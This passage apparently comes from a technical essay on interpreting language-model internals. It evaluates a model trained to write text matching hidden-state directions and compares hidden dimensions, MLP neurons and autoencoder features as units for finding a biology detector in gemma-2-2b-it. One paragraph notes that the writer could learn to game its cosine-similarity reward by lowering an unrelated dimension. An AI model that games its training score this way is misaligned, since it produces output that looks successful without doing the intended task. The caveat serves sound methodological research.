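h_t(x) = hidden vector of the original model at layer 42 on token t
```

The writer first learns from pairs of directions and texts, then improves by reinforcement learning on this score. This requires no human labels, and anyone can check a text by running the original model on it.

On hidden vectors from new texts, the writer's first attempt had an average similarity of 0.80 after the average hidden vector was subtracted, compared with 0.60 for the best match in a 10-million-token collection. The writer also worked on kinds of directions that were not in its training data. A language model was given eight texts for a direction that represents a known concept and had to pick that concept from ten options. It was right 95.8% of the time with the writer's texts and 61.4% of the time with the best matches from the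 collection.

At least one of eight texts activated the autoencoder feature 89% of the time, and 6.5% of features stayed inactive in all 64 attempts. Failures were common for features related to position, such as those for lists and tables, and very rare for topic features. The texts are also too similar to one another. Descriptions based on them covered only 38% of the other passages that activate a feature, compared with 71% for descriptions based on ordinary text.

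The method could also apply to dimension 2106 if someone trained a writer for gemma-2-2b-it. Reversing the direction would produce texts for the negative end, which would be especially useful for dimension 1046. But cosine similarity is a poor score for a dimension with moderate values when another dimension in the model has huge ones. On a token where dimension 2106 is 43 and the other values resemble those on "lipids", the similarity is only about 0.25. Halving dimension 334 would raise it above 0.35 without changing dimension 2106, so the writer might learn to produce text that lowers dimension 334. Standardising the dimensions first would reduce this problem.

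The writer would probably produce fluent, coherent text for a random direction too, so its output needs the same random controls as a list of top tokens.

### Choosing a unit

| Unit | Training cost | Fidelity to the original model | Ease of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden dimension | None | Exact | Usually poor, with a few possible exceptions |
| MLP neuron | None | Exact | Mixed, since many have several meanings |
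| Autoencoder feature | A large set of activations for each autoencoder | Approximate, with an unreadable remainder | Usually best, but features split and absorb one another |
| Dimension of a TopK model | A whole new language model | Exact, but only for the new and weaker model | Promising in a few examples |
| Any direction, read by inversion | Fine-tuning a copy of the model | Anyone can check each text on the original | Fluent examples with little variety |

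A hidden dimension is the right unit for questions about the dimension itself, such as why its values are extreme or what breaks when someone compresses the model. MLP neurons are a better starting point for tracing how a model arrives at an answer, because they need no training and give much smaller circuits. Learned features are better for finding where a model represents a concept such as biology, as long as the investigator checks for gaps and for what the reconstruction leaves out.

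Google has released a set of trained autoencoders for Gemma-2 models, called Gemma Scope, so an investigator would not need to train new ones. The investigator could use half of the exam questions to find the autoencoder feature and the MLP neuron that best separate biology terms from other tokens, then compare both with dimension 2106 on the other half. If the feature or the neuron did clearly better, there would be little reason to keep using the dimension as a biology detector.
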